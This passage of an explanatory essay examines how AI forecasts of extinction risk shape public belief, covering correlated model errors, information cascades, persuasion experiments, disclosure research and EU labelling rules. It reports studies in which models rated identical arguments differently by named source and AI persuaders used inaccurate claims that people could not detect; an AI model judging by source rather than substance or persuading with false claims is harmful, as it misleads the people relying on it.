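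Part of that 0.77 comes from how Spiro measured error, not from shared mistakes. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two ideal forecasters both say 70% for every event in a set, and 70% of the events happen, both are 30 points too low each time an event happens and 70 points too high each time it doesn't. Their errors match perfectly, though neither has made a mistake. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd, but the comparison is fair only if researchers measured those correlations on similar yes-or-no questions.

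The models Spiro tested are also old. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used newer ones on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They tried every permitted way of drawing five forecasts from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained themselves. The best combination used all of these except Kimi. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other.

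Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it helped because its forecasts differed more from the rest. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the others. The exact figures deserve little trust, because Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team on the same 113 questions they scored it on and gave no confidence intervals. They also work for a forecasting company whose method the result supports.

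### Ten models can count as fewer than two

If n sources are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n estimates have independent errors, each with variance s², their average has variance s²/n. When the errors have correlation r, this becomes s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because each error also varies with the other n − 1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the effective number to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

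| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 sources, and no number of further models could raise that above 1.7. The 241 models that Kauk queried would hardly do better than ten. (Spiro gives an effective size of about 1.3 for three models at 0.77. That is the limit for any number of them, and three count as 1.18.)

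The effective number of sources also gives a rough correction for double counting. Ten independent statements with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 59,049 and raise a listener's estimate from 2% to 99.9%. With 1.6 effective sources, the combined ratio is about 3^1.6, which is somewhat under 6, and the listener's estimate should rise to only around 10%. For extinction estimates, though, any value of r is a guess.

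Even the corrected figure may be too high, since the formula accounts only for errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, not for a bias that every model shares. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging their answers would leave most of that error in place. If current models have the same bias on rare events, they will all give answers that are too high when "yes" means extinction.

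### When a good forecast makes a crowd worse

A shared forecast can make each person's estimate more accurate but the average of those estimates less accurate. Suppose 100 people estimate a risk, and each has a typical error of 2 in log-odds, unrelated to anyone else's. These errors largely cancel in the average, which has a typical error of only 0.2. Then they all read the same chatbot's estimate, which has a typical error of 1, and move halfway to it. Each person's typical error drops to about 1.1, but the average's rises to about 0.5, because half of the chatbot's error is now in every answer and doesn't cancel.

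An identity that Aitchison and colleagues use for AI teams shows where the accuracy went:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates.

| | Average squared error of the members | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 4.00 | 3.96 | 0.04 |
| After everyone moves halfway | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes an earlier study in which advice from a chatbot made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. The advice reduced their errors by 2.75 and the spread of their estimates by more, 2.97.

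Crowds can also go wrong because people follow each other. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens in a model they called an information cascade. For example, people might decide one after another whether a warning is justified. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

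1. The first person goes by their own evidence.
2. The second person does the same if it agrees with the first verdict, and tosses a coin if it doesn't.
3. If the first two verdicts match, the third person should join them even if their own evidence disagrees, because two verdicts outweigh one piece of evidence.
4. The third verdict therefore tells the fourth person nothing new, so the fourth joins too, and so does everyone after that.

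With these numbers, a long line of people settles on the wrong verdict about 25% of the time, barely better than the 30% for one person alone. If 101 people had voted on their own evidence without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times. A chatbot that everybody consults before deciding could start a cascade straight away. The model depends on people not sharing their evidence, though. If someone explains why they said 10%, the next person can check the explanation.

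In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer questions about Swiss geography and crime, each question five times. Some students saw other students' answers between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not reliably become more accurate.

Simon Farrell replied that year that the individual students had become more accurate, as the chatbot example would predict. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that the average could improve as well. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the more accurate people tended to change their answers less, which pulled the others towards the truth. In networks with one person at the centre, which seem more like many people using the same chatbot, the result depended on whether the central person's estimate pulled the average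 towards the truth.

Discussion among AI models seems to improve their forecasts only when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), different models given the same information forecast slightly better after seeing each other's reasoning (their average penalty fell from 0.501 to 0.481). Copies of one model did slightly worse, though that change could be due to chance.

### Evidence from forecasting platforms

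Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had already changed human forecasts on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, the crowd's forecasts moved towards those language models would produce, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant shift towards the models' forecasts.

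This result is only weakly reassuring. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for two months. Nobody recorded which forecasters had used it. We can learn very little from the result about people who consult the far better systems of 2026.

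Schoenegger and colleagues predicted that their forecasting assistants would make the crowd less accurate by pulling people towards the same number. Their data didn't consistently support this, but each crowd made only six forecasts, one per question. In the tournament that Abeliuk and colleagues studied, people could see the machine forecasts on the platform but gave them so little weight that most of the spread in opinion would have remained. A platform whose users trusted the machine more would be a better test.

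### Models react to names too

When people ask a chatbot to judge a warning about AI, its answer may depend partly on who the warning is attributed to. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports an experiment in which several models rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1. The text stayed the same while the named source changed. GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about AI and national security at 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and at 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. It rated an argument about civil rights almost the same for both sources, at 0.74 and 0.72 respectively.

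So the model didn't simply lower its ratings whenever CODEPINK was the source. Loi argues that ratings fall when a source seems unlikely to hold the view, although the experiment didn't isolate that cause. He also describes a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale in which DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when no source was given and 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China".

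Loi still wants models to take some account of sources. When nobody can check a claim, who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it are evidence about whether to believe the speaker, as they were in Wood's experiments, but they shouldn't change a rating of how good the argument is. If a chatbot's rating of an executive's warning already allows for the executive's motives, a listener who allows for them again discounts the warning twice. Deleting the executive's name and asking again in a new session shows how much the rating depended on the name.

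Models can also favour humans or algorithms as a class. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, such as predicting the weather. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. They then showed the models ten past predictions from each and asked which predictor to bet on for the next one. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models mostly bet on the algorithm. For students' grades they did so about 70% of the time, although the human was the better predictor in half of the trials.

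Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that most of this had disappeared. The average ratings were about equal, though algorithms came out ahead slightly more often. The newer models were also much better at betting on the predictor with the stronger record. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to believe superforecasters or an AI forecaster about extinction could therefore get a different answer after the chatbot is updated, even with no new evidence about either forecaster.

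### Who can move the shared forecast

A company that trains a popular chatbot, or writes its standing instructions, can change what the chatbot tells all its users on the same day. Suppose the instructions lead the chatbot to put extinction risk at 5% instead of 10%. Users who start at 2% and give the chatbot's estimate a weight of 0.39, the average in Bailey and colleagues' pooled experiments, will end at about 3.2% instead of 5.1%. Averaging the estimates of a million such users doesn't reduce this difference, because the change in instructions shifts all of them in the same direction.

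A chatbot that argues can probably change people's views more than one that only states a number. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people chatted with an AI or a human trying to persuade them. Most of the conversations were about British policy issues and lasted around 14 minutes. The human persuaders included former world debating champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

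| Human opponents | AI's lead, in points out of 100 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence.

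The AI's lead over human debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

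Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. But a person might talk to a chatbot every day, and the experiment didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, so an AI label can't explain the AI's lead over the human persuaders. None of the issues was the probability of extinction, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, while an ordinary chatbot may answer a question about AI risk without trying to persuade.

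Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone can use the most persuasive AI, its suppliers could still tilt a debate by choosing which positions it will argue for. Suppliers have a stake in the debate over AI risk, so an estimate from their chatbot reflects their interest in sounding powerful or safe. No experiment seems to have tested how much these interests affect the estimates.

A user can compare models from companies with different interests, including open models that anyone can run without the developer's standing instructions. If one company's chatbot gives 1% and the rest give 10%, that company may have steered it. If they all give 10%, steering by one company is a less likely explanation, but the companies may share an interest, and their models may have learned the figure from the same survey.

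### When a shared forecaster helps

The argument for a shared forecaster is that most people are poor forecasters, and a well-calibrated machine would bring them all closer to the truth. For someone making a decision alone, this is usually reason enough to use one. In the example of the 100 people, each person's typical error fell from 2 to 1.1, and a person choosing a career or an insurance policy relies on their own estimate, not the crowd's average.

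Surveys, elections and prediction markets pool opinions, so the accuracy of the average matters to them. Whether a shared machine forecaster improves that average depends on how accurate the average already was. If everyone moves their estimate halfway toward the machine's, and the machine's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the average improves only if the machine's typical error is less than about 1.7 times that of the crowd's original average. A machine that is more accurate than a typical member of the crowd can still make the average worse.

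The example assumed that people's errors were unrelated, which is unrealistic for AI risk because people see the same headlines and films. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the squared error of their average starts at 1.23 instead of 0.04. Moving halfway to the chatbot's estimate cuts it to 0.56 if the chatbot's error is unrelated to theirs. But a chatbot that learned from the same headlines would help much less. If its error always rose and fell with the crowd's, the squared error would drop only to 1.11.

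Collecting people's judgements before they see the machine's keeps most of the benefit of both. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining a person's judgement with an AI's, on ten datasets for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In one, the person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, the person and the AI judged separately, and a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer broke any tie. Separate judgements were more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall.

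When the AI was right, people who received its advice but disagreed with it adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice, and the tie-breaking method did about 12 points worse. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain may come from the extra human judgement.

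An organisation surveying people about AI risk could ask for each person's estimate before they consult a chatbot, and combine the chatbot's figure with the average afterwards. Otherwise it may publish a median that partly repeats chatbots' estimates, and later chatbots will learn from that median.

Relying on a single forecaster can be dangerous even if it is more accurate on average. If its estimate of a risk is ten times too low, the governments, insurers and AI companies that rely on it will all be unprepared at once. If they each made their own estimate, some would probably overestimate the risk and prepare too much, while others would prepare too little.

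## Presenting an estimate so that its source is weighed well

A journalist reporting an AI system's estimate of extinction risk can add a warning, say who made the system, or describe its forecasting record. Any of these may change how far readers move, but moving more or less isn't an improvement in itself. Readers should move further for estimates with evidence behind them than for estimates without it. That difference is discernment:

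discernment = average movement for good estimates − average movement for bad ones.

Suppose readers start with a risk estimate of 2% and an AI system gives 10%. In the good case, the system worked out its figure from evidence the readers didn't have. In the bad case, it copied a survey they had already taken into account, so they should stay at 2%. The movements in the table are invented and are in percentage points.

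| What readers see | Good estimate | Bad estimate | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The number and a general warning about AI | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The number and its origin | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The number, its origin and the warning | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The warning halves how much each estimate changes readers' beliefs. Readers who see only the number still can't tell the two estimates apart, and readers who know where it came from lose half of their discernment. The warning could still help if most of the estimates people see are bad.

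Testing a presentation this way takes four groups, because the old and new versions must each appear with a good estimate and a bad one. Each group must also be twice as large as in a comparison of two labels. Detecting a 2-point gain in discernment takes about 1,130 people per group on the same assumptions as before, even after adjusting for first estimates.

Researchers can't wait for the outcome to tell good extinction estimates from bad ones, so they could use questions that resolve within months, or sort estimates by how their authors produced them.

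### Warning people about persuasion

In a September 2026 preprint, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning of a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, people rated their political views, had a conversation of at least three exchanges with an AI instructed to change those views, and rated them again. Randomly selected participants read the warning before the conversation.

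In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The measure combined four questions about housing with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some also learned which side the AI was told to argue.

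| Experiment and warning | Change in persuasion, in points out of 100 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | −1.81 (−2.89 to −0.74) |
| 15 issues, general warning | −3.23 (−6.51 to 0.04) |
| 15 issues, general warning plus the AI's side | −3.50 (−6.93 to −0.06) |

Pooling the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut belief change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). Naming the AI's side had no significant additional effect (p = 0.86).

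The estimate of how much the warning reduced persuasion depends on the method of averaging. People who saw no warning moved 8.42 points on average (interval 0.50 to 16.34). When Orchinik and Rand pooled the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), about a quarter of 8.42. The two calculations weight the issues differently, and the 8.42 is very uncertain. The evidence that the warning reduced persuasion is therefore stronger than the evidence that it cut persuasion in half.

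Some of the 8.42 points of movement may not be persuasion. The AI argued against the starting view of everyone who wasn't near the middle of the scale, and people with extreme first answers tend to give milder ones the second time even without an argument. No warning can remove that part of the movement, so the percentages may understate the share of real persuasion that this one removed.

On a 100-point scale, general trust in generative AI fell 0.83 points more with the warning than without it (the interval runs from 2.35 points more to 0.69 points less). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people from persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still reject an accurate answer. Neither experiment included an AI meant to inform people accurately, so the results don't show whether the warning improves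 discernment, which Orchinik and Rand leave to future work.

The results also concern political attitudes, on issues where both sides have reasonable arguments, rather than the probability of an event, so they may not carry over to factual beliefs. In a study by Costello and colleagues, telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference.

The warning seems most appropriate when someone has a reason to persuade, as with a campaign group's chatbot. Putting it on every AI forecast would probably make accurate forecasts less influential too, and most participants in Caplin and colleagues' study already gave an accurate AI too little weight.

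### Disclosing interests

Readers can also learn what a source stands to gain. Many professions rely on disclosing such interests, but Cain argues in a dissertation on the practice that disclosure works only under demanding conditions. The audience must judge how much the interest has biased the advice and correct for it, and the disclosure itself must do no harm.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. When the researchers disclosed the advisers' conflict of interest, the advice became more biased, and listeners discounted it less than they should have.

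Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra bias. Advisers may feel it is more acceptable to mislead a listener who knows about the conflict, and they may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. For example, an executive who believes the risk is 5% might normally say 8%. Expecting a disclosure to make listeners halve the figure, the executive says 16% instead. If listeners take off only a quarter, they end up at 12%, which is further from the executive's real estimate than the 8% they would have heard without the disclosure.

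This can happen only if the speaker knows about the disclosure in advance. If a journalist adds a line about share ownership after an interview, the line can't make that interview more biased, though executives who expect such lines may adapt what they say.

Listeners may discount a biased source's estimate too little because they misunderstand how bias works. According to Cain, most people think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, while research suggests that the bias is more often unintentional. Someone who decides that an AI executive is sincere may therefore stop discounting the executive's estimate at all. Disclosing a conflict of interest can even raise trust. A patient whose doctor mentions that a drug's manufacturer funds her research might conclude that the doctor is unusually open or well informed.

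People also struggle to ignore a number after hearing it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one. The rest read that it was random, or that its author might have wanted to influence them in either direction. The high and low suggestions moved students' scores about 0.7 standard deviations apart, and the kind of disclosure made no significant difference.

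The experiment had about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and disclosure, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every student also read some disclosure, so the experiment can't show how disclosure compares with no disclosure. Still, it is closer to the case of a bare "10%" than Orchinik and Rand's conversations were. People who have a reason to be suspicious can look for flaws in an argument, but a number alone gives them little to examine.

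Later experiments support parts of the 2005 result. In a direct replication about house prices, Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice with disclosure. Disclosure had little or no detectable effect on the estimates of the people they advised, but pooling the replication with the original study showed that those people lost money because of it. Sah's earlier experiments had found less biased advice with disclosure in some contexts. In *Disclosing advisor’s interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers didn't expect much reaction to disclosure and didn't find deception more acceptable with it.

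Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments more favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Results outside the laboratory are mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a Massachusetts disclosure law that reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. It also cites a 2012 federal law that hardly changed drug companies' average payments to prescribers and led to higher payments to fewer doctors.

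None of this is a reason to hide interests, but a sentence like "the company sells AI" leaves readers to work out for themselves how much to adjust the company's estimate. For AI risk, they may not know whether to adjust it up or down, since alarm can attract investors but also frighten voters. Putting an estimate from someone without that interest next to the company's would probably help more, because readers would have another number to use. An incident that can be checked can also replace an executive's warning, as in Engagious's second script.

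### Detail and expressed confidence

The wording of an answer can matter as much as the facts about its source. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed each of 304 Americans 24 AI answers. Half the answers were about factual claims and half about opinions. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after reading each answer.

The short answers had one fact and one source, while the detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. Both came in hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral and assertive ("undoubtedly") versions. Extra detail moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's side, but the effect of tone was less straightforward.

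| Tone | Average movement towards the AI's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 15.6 |
| Assertive | 13.2 |

Neutral answers were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, while assertive answers weren't significantly more likely than hedged ones to do so. An AI company that wanted to persuade people would therefore have reason to avoid an assertive tone.

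The AI was always right about the factual claims, so people became more accurate whenever they moved towards its answer. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The same detail and neutral tone might also have made a wrong answer more persuasive. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and others in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones.

Tone can help people tell good answers from bad ones only if it matches how reliable the AI actually is. In this experiment, tone carried no information about reliability, because the researchers had a language model write the same content in all three tones. A chatbot that hedged only when its answers were less reliable would give users information about which answers to trust. Wu and colleagues also cite Zhou and others, who found that people were more likely to check an answer themselves after a cue such as "I'm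 not sure".

However, people moved away from the AI's side more often when it hedged, after 22.7% of hedged answers compared with about 17.5% of the others. In about one case in ten, whatever the tone, they had misread which side the AI was on. Someone who reads that AI "might possibly pose some risk of extinction" could take it as a warning or as reassurance. A range such as "between 1% and 20%" expresses doubt without that ambiguity.

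### Records, reasons and definitions

A track record is useful if it is long enough and covers similar questions. Suppose two forecasters each give a set of events a 10% chance, and the events happen 10% of the time for one forecaster and 20% of the time for the other. After 20 such forecasts, the worse forecaster still has a 21% chance of a record at least as good as the better one's expected 2 in 20. After 100 forecasts, the chance of doing at least as well as the expected 10 in 100 is about 0.6%. Readers therefore learn very little from "correct about several recent elections", while "over 300 scored questions, all resolved within five months" lets them judge how long the record is and how much its questions differ from one about extinction by 2100.

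Bailey and colleagues found that people give more weight to advisers whose descriptions suggest high quality. This is good judgment if the descriptions are accurate, but a company that writes its own description is advertising.

Reasons give readers something to judge besides the source, but only if readers can check them. A calculation is easier to check than a paragraph of prose. For example, the last step in Claude Opus's working raised the whole range, and readers could object to that step only if they saw the working and not just "30–40%".

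The annual risk implied by a probability depends on its deadline. If the danger is the same every year, a 30% risk by 2100 is about 0.5% a year, while a 30% risk within ten years is about 3.5% a year. A government deciding how urgently to act would treat these very differently, but "a 30% chance" without a deadline doesn't distinguish them.

A range needs a definition as well. "3% to 30%" could mean that one chatbot gave different answers on different days, that the middle half of a panel's estimates fell between those values, or that one forecaster would be comfortable with any value in that range.

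### What the law requires

Under the current version of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 50*), organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. They are exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility for the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it.

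The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this date, as the law firm Cobalt points out. The only delay within Article 50 is to the requirement that companies that make generative AI add machine-readable marks to its output. They have until 2 December to do this for systems that were on the market before 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

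The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on 20 July that explain what counts as published text and as human review. A reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts; correcting the spelling isn't enough. If an AI changes the substance after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. The rules seem to apply to extinction estimates as follows.

| Case | Must readers see an AI label? |
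|---|---|
| A news site posts an AI-written article on extinction risk after a spelling check | Yes |
| An editor checks the same article's facts, and the publisher takes responsibility for it | No |
| A chatbot gives an estimate only to the person who asked | No, but the person must know they are talking to an AI |
| A private individual posts the chatbot's answer on social media | No |

The label applies to the text rather than the estimate in it. An AI-written summary of a careful expert survey may need a label, but a columnist can type a chatbot's "30%" into an article without one. Readers also can't treat a missing label as proof that a human wrote the text, because AI text that has been reviewed doesn't need one. The machine-readable mark won't help with a bare percentage either, because the Commission exempts short sequences of numbers.

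The Commission hopes that telling people they are dealing with AI will help them calibrate their trust. But the label doesn't show which model produced a number, what prompt it was given or where the number came from, and in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling had no detectable effect on persuasion. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on that experiment, recommends exploring other measures, such as media literacy education.

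Adding more labels may not help either. Google, which has signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse users (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*).

### Rewriting a bad statement

Suppose a reporter's draft contains the sentence "AI says there is a 30% chance of doom". The chatbot in this example (Example 4) and its answers are invented.

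1. **Name the model and the date.** The figure came from Example 4 on 1 October 2026, with web search switched off. A different model, or the same one after an update, might have given another number.
2. **Find the prompt.** The reporter had asked, "If we build superintelligent AI, what is the chance of doom?" So the 30% depends on a condition that the draft leaves out. If the chance of building such AI this century is 50%, and there is no danger otherwise, the overall risk this century is at most 15%.
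3. **Define the harm and the deadline.** The chatbot never explained what it meant by "doom", so no amount of editing can fix the sentence. The reporter has to ask again, this time for the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2100. The answer is 12%.
4. **Repeat the question.** In 20 new sessions, the answers run from 4% to 20%, with a median of 9%. The reporter uses these figures instead of the single 12%.
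5. **Trace the origin.** In 16 of the 20 sessions, the chatbot cites AI Impacts' survey of researchers. The reporter looks it up and finds that the latest median was 10%, for a question that had no deadline and also covered outcomes people survive.
6. **State the interests and the record.** The company that makes Example 4 sells AI systems, and nobody has scored the chatbot's forecasts on anything like extinction.

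The sentence becomes:

> On 1 October 2026, we asked the chatbot Example 4 twenty times for the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2100. Its answers ranged from 4% to 20%, with a median of 9%. Most cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance, with no deadline, of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Those answers may therefore add little to the survey. The chatbot has no track record on such questions. Its maker sells AI systems and could gain or lose from public alarm about them.

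The number fell in this example, but more careful questions could just as easily have raised it. The new version is also much longer, and some readers will skip most of it. If there is room for only a headline, "Chatbot's estimate of AI extinction risk leans on a survey of researchers" is better than any percentage, because it directs readers to the survey and doesn't leave them with a number without its definition.

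The reporter could also leave the chatbot out. If its answers mostly repeat the survey, an article about the survey would give readers the same evidence with one less source to judge.
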